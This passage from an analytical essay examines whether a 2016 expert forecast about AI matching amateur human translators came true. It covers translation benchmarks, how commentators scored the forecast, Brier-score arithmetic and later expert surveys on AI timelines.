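Test sentences may also have leaked into the training data. Costa-jussà and colleagues removed exact copies of FLORES sentences from their training data, but anyone can download FLORES, and developers who train on large parts of the web may have been less careful. The problem is worse with the Bible. Meta's team trained on other parts of it and tested on the Gospel of John, but rival models may well have been trained on that Gospel.

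FLORES has also drawn criticism for the quality of its translations. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked one native speaker of each of four languages to check 50 sentences. The speakers judged 27 correct in Asante Twi, 34 in Japanese, 1 in Jinghpaw (from Myanmar) and 12 in South Azerbaijani. The four sets scored between 40 and 76 out of 100 for quality, below the 90 that FLORES is supposed to meet. The comparison with 90 is uncertain because Taguchi and colleagues could not find the original formula and wrote their own, but one correct sentence in 50 for Jinghpaw is alarming under any formula.

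They also argue that the sentences are too technical and too centered on the English-speaking world. One mentions a "pit stop" in motor racing, for which Jinghpaw has no accepted word. A bilingual person would struggle to translate that sentence too, so it is a poor test of whether software can do what the person can. When they tried a smaller version of NLLB-200 on Jinghpaw folktales and similar narratives, its BLEU score into English was 2.3, against 14.0 on FLORES. But it scored 16.7 on dialogues from a Jinghpaw textbook, so the model does not always score higher on FLORES than on other text.

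Their other experiment is less persuasive. They copied the names from each English sentence, added filler words and submitted the result as a translation. These translations earned an average BLEU score of 0.29, which is close to zero if it is on the same 0–100 scale as their other results.

FLORES's maintainers have responded mainly by repairing and extending it. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task of the Open Language Data Initiative* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) reports seven accepted extensions or revisions of FLORES and related sets. BOUQuET also addresses part of the criticism, because Meta's team wrote its source texts in several languages, not just English, and gave translators whole paragraphs and notes on context.

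Some developers now use AI judges instead of the older metrics. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper from Cohere, reports that two of the leading trained metrics no longer agree well with human ratings, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol to grade translations without a reference translation. It describes WMT24++, which extends the 2024 contest's texts to 55 languages and dialects, as mostly "solved" by the best systems, and the 2026 contest's texts as considerably harder. WMT24++ is probably the fairer test of a forecast about ordinary text in popular languages.

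## How commentators scored the forecast, and what it says about expert forecasting

At least two commentators have checked whether AI had reached each of the 2016 milestones. Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organization Rethink Priorities, and the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) in the magazine *Asterisk*, both marked translation as unmet. Both made their judgments before 2024, the forecast date, and based them on very little evidence about translation.

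In a post published on 1 March 2023, Levermore judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 because many of the judgments were debatable. The experts' median answers implied about nine. He described the post as quick work that he had not checked to his organization's usual standard.

The survey's definition of "feasible" gives a lab up to a year to build the system. Levermore therefore compared what AI had publicly done by February 2023 with what the experts had forecast for February 2022, 5.5 years after the survey. The experts' median answer in the fixed-probabilities framing gave the translation milestone a 50% chance only after seven years, so Levermore's verdict of "false" matches the outcome they considered more likely at 5.5 years.

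### The evidence behind "false"

Alexander was working on a similar project when Levermore's post appeared. He commented that he had counted translation as true after a few quick tests of ChatGPT, and asked whether Levermore had a specific source for marking it false.

Levermore replied that he had asked three acquaintances, two of them fluent in two languages but unskilled at translation and one who had taken a university module in it. All three thought they were better than AI at translating web pages. Levermore called this "questionable anecdata", which is fair, because although two of the three match the person in the survey question exactly, all three were judging their own work and nobody compared the translations blind. Another reader, however, said the software usually translated between English and Italian better than they did, though it struggled with idioms.

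He also pointed to the English edition of the French newspaper *Le Monde*. Agencies translated its articles with the help of an AI tool, and native English-speaking journalists then edited the results. This is evidence about whether AI translation met a professional standard, but a national newspaper would also edit a translation by an untrained bilingual, probably more heavily.

Levermore's last example is closer to the amateur bar. He knew of an organization that still paid bilingual students with no training in translation to translate between English and Chinese. Its chief executive used AI to assist the students but not to replace them. Levermore acknowledged that businesses might be slow to change. Because the students had AI assistance, their continued employment shows at most that a person with software translates better than software alone, which is a different comparison from the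 one in the survey.

Alexander wrote that he now agreed with all of Levermore's verdicts, though he was least sure about translation. His *Asterisk* table then listed translation as unmet, with a forecast date of 2023. He used the plain median of seven years rather than the pooled figure of eight, which gives 2024. The two scorings are therefore not independent, and on translation they rest mostly on Levermore's opinion, which Alexander accepted with some doubt.

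Neither Levermore nor Alexander cited a blind comparison between software and human translators. The most useful comparisons did not exist yet. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks after Levermore's post, and the WMT contests in which software matched many professional reference translations took place in 2024 and 2025. Alexander was also writing before the end of 2023, so even by his own table, an "unmet" forecast was not yet late.

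### How much one verdict matters

Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the experts. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest of the survey's three probabilities. For translation, the median forecasts for those probabilities were 3, 7 and 15 years. At 5.5 years, translation was past the 10% point but short of the 50% point, so he treated the forecast as 10%.

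Levermore did not calculate how the opposite verdict on translation would have changed the experts' score, but his table has the numbers to do so. Marking the milestone false added (0 − 0.1)² = 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, while marking it true would have added (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The difference of 0.80, spread over 32 milestones, is 0.025, so the experts' score would have risen from 0.2125 to 0.2375. That is two-thirds of the way to the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything.

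Much of this effect comes from the rounding. For any forecast *p*, the two verdicts differ by

(1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 1 − 2*p*.

With *p* = 0.1, the two verdicts differ by 0.80. But a straight line between the 10% and 50% points gives the translation forecast a probability of about 35% after 5.5 years. At that probability the verdicts differ by 0.30, which changes the average by less than 0.01.

With *p* = 0.5 the difference is zero. The pooled forecast gave the milestone a 50% chance by 2024, so it scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone was reached. Levermore left out the fixed-years framing because none of its dates had arrived. Its median for translation was 50% within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026, and it also scores 0.25 either way. The outcome for translation therefore cannot show by itself whether the experts forecast well. Testing that requires many 50% forecasts, about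 half of which should come true.

The overall score of 0.21 is close to the 0.215 that a forecaster would have scored on Levermore's verdicts by giving every milestone a 30% chance, although choosing 30% requires knowing roughly how many would come true. To test whether the experts could tell fast-moving areas from slow ones, Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones at random, which gave a much worse score of 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27 under his method. The experts probably knew something about which tasks would come first, but not a great deal.

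About 70% of their error came from six milestones that Levermore counted as 10% forecasts but judged AI had reached, including transcribing speech and writing simple Python code. He found no clear bias in the forecasts' timing overall. Making every forecast 1.5 times longer raised the score to about 0.27, and making them all 1.5 times shorter raised it to 0.29.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts asked researchers about the same milestones again in the summer of 2022. The respondents had published at the same two conferences, but only about 6% of them had also answered in 2016. Alexander gives their median date for translation as 2027, four years later than the 2016 median. Over six years, the expected wait had fallen by only two years, from seven to five.

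The next survey, in October 2023, was much larger, with around 250 estimates per task, compared with 42 for translation in 2016 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Grace and colleagues plot the new date for translation on a chart but do not state the year. The chart appears to list tasks in order of date, and translation comes slightly before producing a convincing imitation of a particular artist's song, which the survey's respondents gave at least an even chance by 2028. The year by which they gave translation a 50% chance was therefore probably between 2024 and 2028.

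It is also unclear whether researchers changed their minds between 2022 and 2023. Among those who answered in the fixed-probabilities framing, the forecast date for translation was about 2.7 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, but the confidence interval runs from 2.3 years later to 7.6 years earlier.

These dates do not show that the milestone was still unmet in late 2023, because Grace and colleagues repeated all the old tasks regardless of whether they thought AI could already do them. Respondents had to say in how many years a task would become feasible, a wording that encourages answers greater than zero. Alexander reports that only a few respondents answered zero for milestones that AI had already reached.

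In 2022, the median respondent expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027. Alexander's judges all agreed that a program called Pluribus had already met it in 2019 by beating leading professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion. By the judges' count, ChatGPT met five more milestones when it came out a few months after the survey, although the median forecasts for those had ranged from four to ten years.

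There may be newer survey answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists only the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. But in July 2025 Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied to a forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024* (AlexChalk, 2025), that "our 2024 survey results should be out soon". They do not seem to have appeared since.

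### Why the date moved back

Alexander suspects that many respondents gave a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than estimating a date. He argues that people who have never thought hard about a question do this, saying a few years for something easy and five to ten for something harder, and that they would say much the same in any year. An answer of "six years" for a task that AI managed in 2023 therefore looks prescient if it was given in 2016 but foolish if it was given in 2022.

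Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast dates for the 32 milestones slipped by a median of three years, and the date for translation slipped by four. The dates should have slipped by six years if respondents forecast the same number of years ahead purely out of habit, and not at all if they had particular dates in mind and learned nothing new. The median slip was halfway between the two.

In 2016, 15 of the 32 tasks had a median forecast of exactly ten years. In 2022, 16 had a median of exactly five years, including tasks as different as folding laundry, winning at poker, matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition and translating text. Researchers are unlikely to have worked out separately that all of these would take the same time. Five years looks like a stock answer, but it is half the stock answer of 2016, so respondents had presumably noticed that the field was speeding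 up.

The survey's conditions would encourage this. Grace and colleagues estimated that the 2023 version took a median of 16 minutes, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Small changes in wording also had large effects. In 2016, respondents asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers put the chance at 50% by 2061, while those asked the same about every occupation put it at 50% by 2138.

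Another possible explanation is that respondents in 2022 read the question more strictly. By then most of them had probably used machine translation for years and seen its mistakes, and a demanding reader could find many reasons to deny that it had reached the required level for the "most popular languages". People close to the survey disagreed about other items. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of Grace's co-authors, held that language models had not met the Python milestone, because they had trained on huge amounts of existing code, while the question describes a system given only a specification and some examples.

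But strictness alone cannot explain why the forecast slipped between the two surveys. The wording had barely changed, so respondents would have had to apply higher standards in the second survey, and to many tasks at once. Thirteen of the other 31 milestones slipped by more than translation did. One was poker, which slipped by eight years even though it leaves much less room for interpretation.

Respondents may also have been unfamiliar with translation research, since AI Impacts assigned the question without regard to specialty, and may not have known how good the best systems were. Unfamiliarity would also explain the poker forecast, since few researchers follow poker. It explains the Python forecast less well, because many researchers write Python every day and the 2022 median forecast was still three years away. The 2023 survey added four more publication venues and found similar opinions,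 but none of the four specializes in translation. Asking people who publish at WMT would be a better test.

People are most likely to fall back on a stock answer when they don't know the field, so unfamiliarity and habit are compatible explanations. Together they explain the pattern across tasks better than a stricter reading does, though strictness may also have affected the translation forecast because that task is loosely worded. The 2027 date is therefore very weak evidence that software in 2022 was still five years from matching an amateur translator.

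But the same reasoning counts against the 2016 forecast. If those respondents were also giving a number of years that sounded reasonable, their apparent accuracy was partly luck, because many moderately hard tasks happened to become feasible five to ten years later. Their median for translation was at least not the usual ten years, so they may have thought about it a little more.

### Other forecasts of AI progress

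By Alexander's count in 2023, the 2016 experts had put six milestones too early and six too late, while the 2022 respondents had put nine too late and none too early. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI and many expecting very rapid progress. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (40%, against an actual 40.7%), somewhat too high on a test of fixing software bugs, and too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against 82%). They underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was $30.4 billion instead of the $16 billion they expected, and overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose, giving a 60%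 chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. Epoch AI concludes that these forecasters were mostly right about benchmark scores but less reliable about risks and real-world effects, probably in part because they had less good data on those effects to extrapolate from.
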